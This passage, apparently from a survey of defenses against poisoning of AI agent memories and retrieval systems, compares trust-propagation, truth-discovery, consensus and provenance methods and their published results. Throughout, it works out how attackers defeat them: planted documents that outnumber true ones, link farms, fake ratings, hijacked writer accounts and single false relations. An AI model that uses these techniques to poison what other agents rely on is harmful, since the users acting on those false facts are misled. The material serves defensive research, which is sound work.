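| The true relation and two attacker documents | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The false relation overtakes the true one because it receives trust from both quoted documents. If each relation's score were its largest contribution instead of the sum, the false relation would score 0.20 and stay below the true one. Removing links for quotations that don't express agreement restores the original scores of 0.72 for the true relation and 0 for the false one.

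Splitting also gives relations in long documents too little trust. If D1 were a handbook containing fifty relations, each would score 0.014. TrustRank's reason for splitting doesn't apply here, since a handbook that also covers Madrid is no less reliable about Lisbon. The memory could instead pass D1's full trust to every relation in it. But the limit on an attacker's total gain depends on splitting. Without splitting, an attacker who edited D1 could give full trust to any number of false relations.

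### Scoring sources and claims together

Seeded trust needs someone to check a few sources first. Truth discovery instead estimates the reliability of sources from their claims (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015, *A Survey on Truth Discovery*). A source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. Because each estimate depends on the other, a program computes them by iteration, as with PageRank.

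TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu introduced in 2007, is an early example. In the simple form given in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), it has two rules:

- T(s) = the average of C(v) over all claims v that source s makes
- C(v) = 1 − Π(1 − T(s)), where the product covers every source s that makes claim v

T(s) is the source's trustworthiness and C(v) is the confidence in the claim. The second rule treats sources as independent, so a claim is wrong only if every source behind it is wrong. The full method also raises a claim's score when other sources make similar claims. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* links this adjustment to the method's weaker results on data with many conflicts.

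These rules fail in the registry example. If all four documents start with a trust of 0.8, the true relation gets a confidence of 0.8 and the false one, which three documents state, gets 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. In the next round, the attacker's documents have a trust of 0.992 and D1 still has 0.8, so each further round raises the false relation's confidence while the true one's stays the same.

### Separating a bad source from a bad extraction

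Google's *Knowledge-Based Trust* uses the same circular reasoning but accounts for two possible sources of a false triple, a false page or software that misread a true one. Agent memories share this complication. In an earlier Google study, extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages.

The paper uses Barack Obama's nationality as its example. Four web pages give it as USA, two as Kenya, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs read the eight pages, and some make mistakes. If every extraction counts as a vote, USA and Kenya tie at 12 votes each.

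To break the tie, the model first estimates what each page contains. Each extractor has a recall R, the chance that it finds a fact that is on the page, and a false-alarm rate Q, the chance that it reports a fact that isn't. The model adds ln(R/Q) for each extractor that reports the fact and ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)) for each that doesn't. The best extractor in the example has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so it adds 4.6 if it reports the fact and −4.6 if it doesn't. The worst has R = Q = 0.17, so it adds 0 in either case. The model then converts the total into a probability that the page contains the fact.

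It then weighs the pages against each other. A page with accuracy A, meaning that a value it gives is correct with probability A, has a vote of

ln(nA / (1 − A))

where n is the number of possible false values. The probability of a value is proportional to e raised to the sum of its votes. With A = 0.6 for every page and n = 10, each vote is worth 2.7. USA then gets 10.8 and Kenya 5.4, which makes the probability of USA 0.995.

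Finally, the model updates each page's accuracy:

A(w) = Σ p(stated) p(true) / Σ p(stated)

The sums cover every fact that any extractor reported from page w. p(stated) is the probability that the page contains the fact, and p(true) is the probability that the fact is correct. A misreading has a low p(stated), so it hardly affects the page's score. In an agent memory, separating these two probabilities would keep a writer's trust score from falling because an LLM misunderstood a message.

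Google tested the model on 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages. The model scored the 119 million pages from which it estimated that the extractors had correctly taken at least five triples. About three quarters of the pages had yielded fewer than five triples, whether correctly extracted or not. For these pages, Google also tried pooling evidence across a website.

A simpler model that didn't separate pages from extractors estimated probabilities with an average squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.105 for the new model. Setting the initial accuracies with Freebase, a public database of facts, cut the new model's error to 0.054, a larger improvement than the one from switching models. Part of that gain may only reflect agreement with Freebase, which also supplied more than half of the answers used to grade the estimates.

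Freebase serves a similar role here to the seeds in TrustRank. But TrustRank's walk keeps returning to its seeds, while later rounds of this model can move the accuracies away from their initial values.

### Repeated claims are not independent evidence

Both truth-discovery methods treat each source as independent evidence. This fails if sources copy from each other, as web sources often do. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example of five databases that list the employers of five researchers. One database is completely correct, but two others copied a third one, including its mistakes, so a majority vote picks the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

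Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for shared errors. Two accurate sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake independently. If ε is the error rate and there are n possible false values, two independent sources give the same true value with probability (1 − ε)² and the same false value with probability ε²/n. With the settings they used for book data (ε = 0.2, n = 100, and copiers that take 80% of their values from the original), a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 400, a shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by five. The method then gives a known copier's vote a fifth of the normal weight.

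They tested this on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores. The task was to find each book's authors, and they marked the results against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting bookstores by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Accuracy and copying together | 87% |
| The same, plus similarity between author lists | 89% |

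In a simulation where four fifths of the sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copies did worse than a plain majority vote. The copied sources agreed with each other, so they looked accurate and gained influence.

The method also resists crude attacks. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, a thousand copies of one bad source could not change any accepted value. But when the copiers took only half their values from the bad source and chose the rest at random, they looked independent, and six of them were enough to change accepted values.

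An agent's memory may contain too little text from each writer for this method. Fewer than 1% of bookstore pairs had at least ten books in common, and three accounts that each send one message have only one claim to compare. The method also can't count a shared claim as a shared error until it has classified the claim as false. If the attacker's three documents win the first vote in the registry example, the method treats their agreement as a shared truth, which is only weak evidence of copying.

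Checking for copies can also make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower, according to *Scaling up Copy Detection* by Li, Dong and colleagues. *Knowledge-Based Trust* left copy detection at web scale as an open problem. An agent's memory is much smaller than the web and can record where each item came from as it arrives, so the agent could often look up whether an item was copied instead of inferring it.

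### Asking a language model to score one triple

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 skip the graph and score each triple directly. In *Less is More* (2025), an LLM gives every triple a reliability score, and the system deletes those below a threshold. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, ask an LLM whether the two entities are real and whether the relation between them holds, and then have it give a credibility score from 0 to 10. The system ranks triples by

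reliability = w × relevance + (1 − w) × credibility

where w sets the balance and relevance measures how similar the triple is to the question. It then builds chains of highly ranked triples and answers from those.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets that require linking several facts. They added one document of LLM-written misinformation per question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with the model Llama 3 8B, for one of the system's two versions:

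| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary retrieval, one false document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| ReliableRAG without triple scoring | 37.8 | 30.1 | 17.2 |
| ReliableRAG with an LLM's scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG with ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

Ideal scores add 12 to 16 points over no scoring, so knowing which triples to trust helps a lot. But the LLM's own scores add at most 2.5 points, and nothing on one dataset. Most of the system's practical benefit seems to come from breaking documents into triples and chaining them.

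An LLM would probably do even worse on an agent's private facts. It may know who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, but its training wouldn't include who approves travel for an office in Lisbon. Every candidate approver is a real person, and every version of the relation is plausible.

Other systems compare the triple with its source text. *GraphMERT* (2025) has an LLM check that the text supports a medical triple and that the triple is well formed, and it assumes the text comes from a trustworthy source. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) proposes a similar check and a confidence score based on the probabilities the LLM assigned to the triple's words as it wrote them. These methods can catch extraction errors, but a lie the LLM copied faithfully would pass. *TRIAGE* also measures how many triples appear in at least two documents, a test an attacker can pass by writing two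 documents. Its measures are mostly proposals so far, with only a small proof of concept.

*From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) describes a system that combines textual evidence with what the graph already contains:

confidence = base × evidence type × evidence strength + adjustment

The evidence type is 1.0 if the text states the fact explicitly, 0.85 if it implies it and 0.7 if the LLM inferred it. The adjustment is +0.15 if earlier triples support the new one, +0.1 if the new one refines them, −0.3 if they contradict it and 0 if it is entirely new.

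The score depends on what entered the memory first. Suppose two messages explicitly name different Lisbon approvers, each with a base of 0.9 and full evidence strength. The first to arrive gets 0.9, and the second gets 0.6 because it contradicts the first. An attacker who writes first therefore gets the higher score. A second message from the same attacker counts as support because the formula has no term for who wrote the text. The system also includes expert review, which could catch such a case.

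### Problems that remain

Even a source that deserves its high score can contain one false fact. *Knowledge-Based Trust*'s formula gives a page with an accuracy of 0.99 a vote of 6.9 when n is 10. Correcting that page's mistake would take three independent pages with an accuracy of 0.6, because two add up to only 5.4. The model can score a source separately for each type of relation, which helps if a website is accurate about birthdays but not birthplaces. It doesn't help if an attacker plants one false approver.

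Attackers can exploit this. In the simulation by Dong and colleagues, four attackers could falsify one value if the source they copied told the truth about everything else. Falsifying five values took more than 700 attackers. Copy detection therefore protects best against attacks that falsify many values, but the false relation in Luo and colleagues' ShadowMerge needs to change only one.

Facts also change, so an accurate source can still be out of date. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava) tracked 12 websites that listed Manhattan restaurants in early 2009. The New York Times listings introduced almost no errors, but only 38% of the changes they recorded appeared without delay, and they included 75 restaurants that had closed. Phone calls to 467 restaurants that at least one site had dropped confirmed that 280 had closed. A majority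 vote found 93% of the closures, but 30% of the restaurants it marked as closed were open. Modelling how quickly each site updated and whether it copied others reduced these false alarms to 14%, but found 87% of the closures.

In the Lisbon memory, an old policy from a trusted registry would keep supporting João Pinto as approver after Marta Reyes took over. If the memory favoured newer relations to correct this, an attacker could present a false approver as an update, so the score must also depend on who reported the change.

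Every score also depends on whether the software merged entities correctly. If the company has two employees named Marta Reyes and the graph has one node for both, a trusted record about one supports relations about the other. Missed merges also cause errors. In an example from TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues, a graph has separate nodes for Christopher Nolan and Chris Nolan, so an agent can miss that two films share a director even when each triple has high confidence. Similarly, a false approver stored under "Lisbon branch" would never conflict with the true one under "Lisbon office". Never merging entities isn't a solution, because *Less is More* proves that a graph system without merging is no better than ordinary retrieval.

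Finally, a true relation that no seed reaches scores 0, just like a false one, which is the same problem TrustRank had with honest pages that nobody linked to. This would happen often in an office memory, where most facts come from ordinary conversations and few appear in an approved policy. If an employee correctly reports that the Lisbon approver has changed, the report gets the same score as an attacker's until someone trusted confirms it.

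## Does spreading trust across agreeing and conflicting documents work?

An unchecked document can gain trust by agreeing with a checked one. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) applies this idea in TrustPropRAG, a system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an LLM answers each question from a few documents that a search step returns. TrustPropRAG scores whole documents instead of relations, and its seeds are documents that users have rated. It gave more correct answers than the methods it was compared with on every question set. However, those methods had no ratings, and part of the gain came from simulated information about sources.

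### How TrustPropRAG sets its scores

TrustPropRAG adds a support edge between two documents if they come from the same source. It also runs a natural language inference (NLI) model on every pair of documents, which classifies whether one text supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. TrustPropRAG adds a support or contradiction edge in the first two cases. Each edge added this way has a confidence c, the probability the NLI model assigned to its classification.

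Every document i has a trust score tᵢ between 0 and 1. The program chooses all the scores together so that a total penalty, called the loss, is as small as possible. The edges contribute

edge loss = Σ c(tᵢ − tⱼ)² over support edges + Σ c(tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)² over contradiction edges

A support edge adds nothing if its two documents have equal scores. A contradiction edge adds nothing if the two scores add up to 1, as 0.9 and 0.1 do. User ratings contribute

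feedback loss = Σ (tᵢ − yᵢ)² over rated documents

where yᵢ is 0.9 for a document that users rated reliable and 0.1 for one they rated unreliable. Li and Chen give the two losses equal weight. In practice, the ratings could come from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, with software tracing the answer back to the documents behind it.

To get starting scores, the program adds up the confidences of each document's support edges, subtracts those of its contradiction edges, and rescales the results to run from 0.3 to 0.7. It then adjusts the scores in up to 1,000 small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

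When a question arrives, TrustPropRAG ranks documents by

rank = w × trust + (1 − w) × similarity to the question

and gives the top five to the LLM. The best value of w in Li and Chen's tests was 0.6, and anything from 0.5 to 0.8 worked about as well. The prompt labels each document as high trust (0.7 or more), low trust (0.3 or less) or medium, and tells the LLM to prefer the first group and discount the second.

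### Two planted documents against one true one

A three-document example shows why the ratings matter. An attacker has planted two documents that support each other, and both contradict the only true one. Every edge has a confidence of 1. The scores come from solving the published formulas, not from an experiment.

Each planted document has one support edge and one contradiction edge, for a total of 0. The true document has two contradiction edges, for a total of −2. After rescaling, the planted documents start at 0.7 and the true one at 0.3. The loss is already zero, because the planted documents have equal scores and each of those scores adds up to 1 with the true document's score. The program therefore leaves the scores unchanged, and the prompt tells the LLM to trust the two planted documents and discount the true one.

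The edges alone cannot correct this. Any scores of p for each planted document and 1 − p for the true one give zero loss, so the formulas fit equally well whether the two planted documents are unreliable or the true one is. A single user rating is enough to remove the ambiguity. If the user rates the true document reliable, the only scores with zero loss are 0.9 for the true document and 0.1 for each planted one. Rating either planted document unreliable has the same effect.

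The contradiction term treats exactly one of two conflicting documents as right, which is a problem when there are more than two candidates. Suppose the Lisbon memory holds three records, each naming a different travel approver, and a user confirms the one that names Marta Reyes. The two wrong records also contradict each other, so a low score for one raises the other's. Reyes's record scores 0.67 and the others score 0.44 each. The right record ranks first, but its score is too low for the high-trust label.

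The same assumption can raise trust in a false document because it disagrees with another false document. If only those two are linked and a user rates one unreliable, the other's trust score rises to 0.9. This is a form of the enemy-of-an-enemy problem from distrust propagation.

### How far one rating travels

Li and Chen prove a limit on how much a change in the ratings can move a document's score:

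|change in tᵢ| ≤ Σ gₖ q^d(i,k), with q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)

The sum covers the rated documents k. The term gₖ is proportional to the change in document k's rating, and d(i,k) is the number of edges on the shortest path between k and i. κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and it measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. If κ is 100, then q is 0.82 and the limit falls to 37% of its original size after five edges.

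This result only gives an upper limit on a rating's influence, though Li and Chen take it to mean that a few well-placed ratings can be effective. In practice, a rating's influence fades when other ratings conflict with it. For example, if three documents are joined in a row by support edges, with a good rating at one end and a bad one at the other, their scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Without the bad rating, all three would score 0.9, and so would every document in a much longer row.

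A wrong edge is more dangerous in TrustPropRAG than in TrustRank, because TrustPropRAG doesn't split a document's trust among its edges. Suppose the NLI model wrongly decides that a well-rated document supports a planted one, and a hundred other planted documents support the planted one. With no other ratings or contradictions nearby, the exact solution gives all 101 planted documents a score of 0.9.

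Li and Chen point out that the effect of a mislabelled edge shrinks with distance. That helps if the errors are accidental and scattered across the corpus, but an attacker would try to cause one right next to the planted document.

### Results on three question sets

Li and Chen drew 300 questions from each of the standard collections MS MARCO, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. For half of the questions, they added fluent, relevant documents that supported a wrong answer. The resulting corpora had 805, 893 and 1,037 documents. Unless stated otherwise, the results use correct simulated ratings for 30% of the documents.

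The main measure, exact match, is the share of answers that contain the reference answer. The table shows averages over three LLMs using MiniLM, one of the three search methods. Its last two columns give the share of the five documents returned by the search that were true.

| Question set | Exact match, ordinary retrieval | Exact match, best rival | Exact match, TrustPropRAG | True documents, ordinary retrieval | True documents, TrustPropRAG |
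|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 54% | 88% |
| NQ | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 48% | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 49% | 92% |

TrustPropRAG beat the best competing system by 0.03 to 0.11 with all three search methods. It also helped stronger LLMs. With GPT-5, its average exact match across the three question sets was 0.23 higher than with ordinary retrieval.

Li and Chen then switched parts of the system off, using MS MARCO and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

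| Version | Exact match | True documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.28 | 54% |
| Trust labels in the prompt, without computed scores | 0.27 | 54% |
| Computed scores, used only in the prompt | 0.35 | 54% |
| Computed scores, used only for ranking | 0.41 | 87% |
| Computed scores, used for both | 0.46 | 88% |

Most of the improvement came from keeping planted documents out of the top five. Telling the LLM which documents to trust added another 0.05, but only when the trust scores were informative.

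Rating 30% of a corpus this small takes about 240 to 310 ratings, or roughly one per test question. The corpora contained only documents collected or written for those questions, so many ratings applied directly to documents the LLM would read. A company's assistant would have far more documents per rating. Li and Chen also don't report how often the LLM gave the planted answer, so the tests provide no attack success rate.

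One test used conflicts that arose naturally on the web, with no planted documents. On 100 questions, exact match was 0.59 with TrustPropRAG, 0.56 with the best competing method and 0.48 with ordinary retrieval, so TrustPropRAG's lead over the competing method was only three questions.

### What the simulated sources gave away

Building same-source edges requires knowing where each document came from, and MS MARCO and NQ don't include that information. Li and Chen therefore invented sources. They divided the true documents among one set of sources and the planted documents among another, so every same-source edge joined two true documents or two planted ones. A single rating could therefore label a whole group correctly.

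A real source, such as an office chat channel, may carry a thousand accurate messages and one false one, and edges between them would pass trust from the accurate messages to the false one.

Li and Chen measured what these edges contributed by removing them. The results are for MS MARCO and NQ together, with GPT-4o mini:

| Version | Exact match | True documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.31 | 51% |
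| Ratings applied only to the rated documents | 0.36 | 62% |
| Ratings spread along NLI edges only | 0.44 | 79% |
| Ratings spread along NLI and same-source edges | 0.49 | 92% |

Without the invented sources, the gain over ordinary retrieval falls from 0.18 to 0.13. Spreading the ratings still scores 0.08 higher than using them only where users gave them. Some of that difference may come from the trust labels in the prompt, because the paper doesn't say whether the version without spreading used them. The study's best evidence that propagation itself works is that the share of true documents in the top five rose from 62% to 79%, since the prompt can't affect which documents get there.

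Spreading trust worked even though the NLI edges were poor. Li and Chen counted a contradiction edge as correct if it joined a true document to a planted one, and a support edge as correct if it joined two true documents or two planted ones. By that standard, about two thirds of the edges on MS MARCO and NQ were correct, and the NLI model missed around four fifths or more of the possible edges. The edges might be better or worse in a real memory, since planted documents written to contradict a known answer are probably easier to catch than subtle lies.

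Comparing every pair of documents also becomes slow as a memory grows. TriviaQA's 1,037 documents made about 537,000 pairs, and building the graph took 18 minutes on one graphics card, while computing the scores took less than half a second. A memory with 100,000 records would have about five billion pairs, so the system would have to compare only records that are likely to be related.

### Mistaken ratings and dishonest ones

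TrustPropRAG did better with ratings than without them on MS MARCO, even when Li and Chen randomly flipped up to 40% of the ratings. It also needed fewer ratings than the main tests used, since most of the improvement came from rating the first 10% of documents.

An attacker's ratings wouldn't be random. Anyone who can write to a shared memory can probably also click thumbs-up, and Li and Chen didn't test that. The three-document example shows what could happen, again by solving the formulas:

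| Documents rated reliable | True document | First planted document | Second planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The true one | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The true one and the first planted one | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The feedback loss does not account for who gave a rating, so one dishonest rating cancels an honest one, and enough fake accounts could outweigh the honest users if the system accepted ratings from them. A rating is safe to use as a seed only if it comes from someone the operator has reason to trust.

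### ClaimTrust: when seeds count for too little

Qian, Li and Wang (2025), in *ClaimTrust*, also spread trust along support and contradiction edges, but gave their seeds much less influence. Their formula for a document's score is

s = α s₀ + (1 − α)(P − N + 1)/2

with α = 0.15. The starting score s₀ is 1 for a document known to be reliable and 0.5 for any other. P is the average score of the documents that support it, N is the average score of those that contradict it, and either is 0 if there are none.

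Under this formula, two documents that support each other and have no other edges both rise to a score of 0.8696, regardless of their content. Qian and colleagues published sample output in which four of the first ten or so documents have exactly this score.

Knowing which document is true doesn't fix the three-document example either. With no seeds, the planted documents score 0.73 and the true one 0.19. If the true document starts at 1, the planted documents still score higher, at 0.65 to 0.30. Only 15% of a document's score comes from its starting value, and the two planted documents supply the rest. With TrustPropRAG's loss, by contrast, one unopposed rating determines all three scores.

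Qian and colleagues tested ClaimTrust on 814 political news articles from May and June 2017, from a public collection of real and fake news. An LLM extracted 2,173 claims. The team compared the 4,036 most similar pairs and found 965 cases of support or contradiction. They then asked 200 questions, with and without trust scores in the ranking.

The expected answer appeared in 1.5% of responses (3 of 200) either way. The average quality grade from an LLM judge rose from 0.365 to 0.406. With so few correct answers, the test is weak evidence on whether the scores helped. The paper also states that real articles scored higher than fake ones, but doesn't give either group's average.

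Jia and colleagues, who developed AuthRank for reports on cyberattacks, found two further weaknesses in ClaimTrust. A false claim gains authority if its document also contains many true ones. An attacker could also use the negative edges between contradicting documents to lower the scores of legitimate ones, so AuthRank has no negative edges.

### AuthRank: authority without seeds

AuthRank links each report to earlier, similar ones and weights each link by an LLM's judgement of how closely the later report continues the earlier one. It runs ordinary PageRank on these links, with α = 0.15. It then lowers the scores of old reports, adds a bonus based on the average score of each author's earlier work, and rescales the results from 0 to 1. To answer a question, it fetches the most similar passages, twice as many as it needs, and keeps the half with the highest authority scores.

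On a version of MS MARCO with one to five planted documents per question, spreading trust across documents improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The data had no dates or authors, so the adjustments for age and authorship had no effect.

Jia and colleagues also built a collection of about 300 excerpts on hacker groups and planted ten false excerpts for each of five questions. The LLM answered four correctly. In those four, the best genuine source had an authority score between 0.85 and 0.94, while the best planted excerpt had between 0.25 and 0.33. For one question about the group Cozy Bear, the search returned a single genuine article among the planted ones, and the LLM still followed it, whereas a majority vote would have picked the false answer. For the fifth question, the search returned only planted excerpts, and the LLM declined to answer.

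A last test imitated an attacker who publishes a fake blog post calling a web domain harmless before using the domain in an attack. The LLM repeated the post's claim without AuthRank, but replied that it had no reliable information when AuthRank was used.

These demonstrations cover only a handful of questions, and the attackers in them did not try to gain authority. An attacker could do so with a small link farm. If they planted one report and then nine later ones that the LLM linked only to the first, the first report's PageRank would be 8.65 times that of a report with no incoming links. This would work even if the agreement between the reports were weak, because the formula divides each link's weight by the total weight of all links leaving the same report, so a report's only link always gets full weight.

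Jia and colleagues list this kind of authority farming and the impersonation of respected authors as threats for future work. One remedy they suggest is to start authority from a small set of verified authors, which would make AuthRank much more like TrustRank. They also acknowledge that a genuine first report from an unknown author gets a low score, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

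### Trusting the majority

Other defenses look for agreement among the retrieved documents instead of using trust scores. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM answer the question from each document separately. An NLI model then marks which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents.

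Spreading trust this way works well against a single false document. On 100 questions about recent news, one false document ranked tenth cut the accuracy of ordinary retrieval with the model Mistral 7B from 64% to 17%. ReliabilityRAG's accuracy was 70% with or without the false document.

The method fails when planted documents outnumber honest ones that answer the question. In the three-document example, it would keep the two planted documents and drop the true one. Shen and colleagues prove that it keeps exactly the honest documents if fewer than half are planted and the NLI model makes no mistakes. With an imperfect model, their proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents. In simulations with realistic error rates, the method withstood up to about three planted documents out of ten, or seven out of twenty.

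Those limits count only relevant documents, and a real search also returns many unhelpful ones. In the three question sets that Shen and colleagues used, only 19–31% of the retrieved documents contained the right answer. The system discards documents from which the LLM can't answer, so if it retrieves ten, perhaps two or three legitimate ones remain in the vote. An attacker could match them by planting two or three documents. For their tests with several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced the unhelpful documents with reworded copies of helpful ones, which made those tests easier for the defense than a real search would be.

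*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) applies the same principle to an agent's memory. The agent retrieves several stored records and reasons from each separately. An LLM then flags any reasoning that departs from the consensus, and the agent saves it as a lesson about what to avoid. On an agent that handles health records, a known poisoning attack succeeded every time without a defense and 6–36% of the time with A-MemGuard. The improvement on general-knowledge questions was smaller, between 5 and 19 percentage points.

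In one series of tests on the health agent, retrieving eight records instead of two cut the attack success rate from 42% to 4%. More records help only if most of them are benign, and Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) showed that A-MemGuard fails once planted records form the consensus, with attacks succeeding every time on a health-record agent.

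Trust scores could make up for a lack of honest documents. Shen and colleagues also describe a version for long lists that repeatedly draws small random samples, choosing documents in proportion to a reliability weight. It then looks for agreement among the samples' answers. Its guarantee depends on the planted documents' share of the total weight, not on how many there are. If that share is 10% and the system draws 20 samples of two documents each, there is about a 98% chance that at least half of the samples contain no planted documents. Shen and colleagues took the weights from search rank, but trust scores that spread from vetted seeds could replace them. A planted document that no seed reaches would then have no weight, so the system would never draw it.

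Without such weights, these methods have little to count in a graph memory. If the graph merges duplicates, it may hold each relation only once, no matter how many people stated it. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, had to make its version of A-MemGuard skip the consensus check when there was only one record, because there was nothing to compare it with. The three Lisbon approvers pose a similar problem because each relation contradicts the other two. The largest consistent set therefore contains one relation, and ReliabilityRAG would keep whichever the search ranked first. In the ShadowMerge tests, a false relation that got into the graph usually ranked first.

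## Can a relation inherit trust from its writer and its history?

If a graph memory stores each relation only once, it can't count how many sources agree, so trust in a relation has to depend on where it came from. A relation could inherit trust from its writer's track record or from the items that went into it. Systems from 2026 try both. Each approach works only while the memory holds a correct record of where its contents came from, and ordinary summarising can erase that record.

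### A track record for each writer

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory that runs on the user's own computer and serves several AI agents. It keeps a trust score for each agent and blocks writes and deletions by any agent whose score is below 0.3. In the version Bhardwaj tested, the score is the average of a Beta distribution, a standard way to turn good and bad observations into a probability:

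trust = g / (g + b)

An agent's good behaviour adds to g, and its bad behaviour, such as writing something that contradicts the memory, adds to b. A new agent starts with g = 2 and b = 1, so its trust is 0.67.

Bhardwaj ran agents through 200 operations each. When one of ten agents wrote poison from the start, its trust score ended at 0.048, compared with 0.946 for the other nine. In a harder test, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began to write contradictory content. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

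That is low enough to block the agent, but the memory accepted its writes until the score crossed 0.3. The published scores fit g rising from 2 to about 9 in the good phase and b rising from 1 to about 28 in the bad phase. If every bad write counted equally, these values imply that the agent got about 77 of them into memory before the block.

The paper also describes a second update rule, with a similar result. Every agent starts with a score of 1.0, and each signal changes the score by δ/(1 + 0.01n), where n is the number of signals so far and δ is −0.02 for a contradictory write. A new agent could then make 42 contradictory writes before being blocked. 100 good operations beforehand would double that number to 84, assuming that the score cannot exceed 1.

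A writer's trust score can stop a long poisoning campaign, but the first false relation arrives while its writer still looks reliable, and the ShadowMerge attack needed only one. SuperLocalMemory also saves the writer's trust score at the time of writing with each record, so the first poisoned record would have a score of about 0.9. Once someone notices the problem, an operator can use the saved agent name to find everything that agent wrote.

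The choice of signals creates two further weaknesses. An employee who correctly reports that Marta Reyes has replaced João Pinto as Lisbon travel approver contradicts the memory, just as an attacker does. A blocked attacker who can register a new agent starts again with a trust score of 0.67 or 1.0, well above the threshold, whereas EigenTrust gives newcomers no trust until a trusted user vouches for them.

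### Reputation by topic

An office manager may be reliable about travel approvers and know nothing about drug doses. *TrustFlow* addresses this by giving each agent a reputation for particular topics. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, represents reputation as a list of 384 numbers, in the same form as the embedding of a piece of text. With α as the restart probability, agent j's reputation is

R(j) = (1 − α) Σ w(i,j) f(R(i), e(i,j)) + αT(j) + C(j)

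The sum covers every agent i that has used j's services, and w(i,j) is the share of i's interactions that went to j, weighted by importance. T(j) comes from j's own public content, and C(j) from outside signals such as payments. The new part is f, which passes on only the reputation relevant to the interaction. The embedding e(i,j) represents the content of that interaction. If a respected medical agent hires a coding agent, little of its medical reputation passes to the coding agent.

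Seliuchenko tested this on 50 agents in eight fields, using ten search queries, and measured the share of the top five results that came from the right field.

| Attack | Top-five results from the right field |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Two false finance agents boost each other and contact well-connected agents | 78% |
| Two false medical agents do the same within medicine | 74% |
| A malicious agent passes reputation through a clean intermediary | 78% |
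| Five finance agents form a vote ring | 80% |

These figures are weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. With ten queries and five results each, four points is two results out of 50. A malicious finance agent also counts as a correct result for a finance query, so a successful vote ring could raise the score. Seliuchenko's report that malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30% is better evidence. The restarts are another concern, because T(j) gives a starting reputation to any agent with public content, vetted or not.

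TrustFlow ranks agents for hire and doesn't score what they write. A graph memory could give each relation its writer's reputation on the relation's topic, but that score would still be a prediction from the writer's past behaviour. If an attacker took over an expert's account, the relations the attacker wrote would inherit the expert's high score.

### Trust along a memory's ancestry

A relation also has a history. An agent may read a web page, write a note about it, and later fold the note into a summary. MAP-Graph, a shared memory for teams of agents, follows such chains back to their sources. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, first remove any record that the requesting agent has no permission to read. They then rank the rest by similarity to the question multiplied by a trust score, which is itself a product of six factors:

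trust = S × I × F × P × V × A

- S is the lowest trust label among the record's original sources, or 0.80 if the memory has no source on file.
- I starts at 1 and shrinks if the ancestry contains a problem. An untrusted or poisoned ancestor multiplies it by 0.25, a private one by 0.45 and a revoked one by 0.15.
- F falls slightly with each rewriting. A summary, for example, costs 0.10.
- P is 1 if the agent may read the record and 0 otherwise.
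- V is a bonus of 5% for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 20%.
- A is the reliability of the writer, normally 0.95.

Suppose the agent summarises a web page that names a false travel approver, and the page has a trust label of 0.2 and is marked untrusted. The summary's trust is about 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.04. If the memory loses the link to the page, S becomes 0.80 and I becomes 1, so the same summary's trust rises to about 0.7. The bonus has a similar flaw. If the attacker's page is summarised with four reputable documents, the summary's trust rises by 20%, even if none of those documents mentions the approver.

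Before the agent acts, a separate check examines the records behind the action. It blocks any high-risk action based on a record with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor. Other actions need a trust score of at least 0.60, and a plain answer needs at least 0.30.

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks about office work, software and research. The right decision was to allow the action in 960 tasks and to block it, censor it or ask for more evidence in the others. MAP-Graph made exactly the right decision 72.70% of the time. It scored 94.96% on task success, a more lenient measure that accepts any safe refusal where the action should not go ahead. A system that refused everything would score 64% on that measure, but MAP-Graph also allowed 90.22% of harmless tasks.

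The tests with parts removed show where the protection came from:

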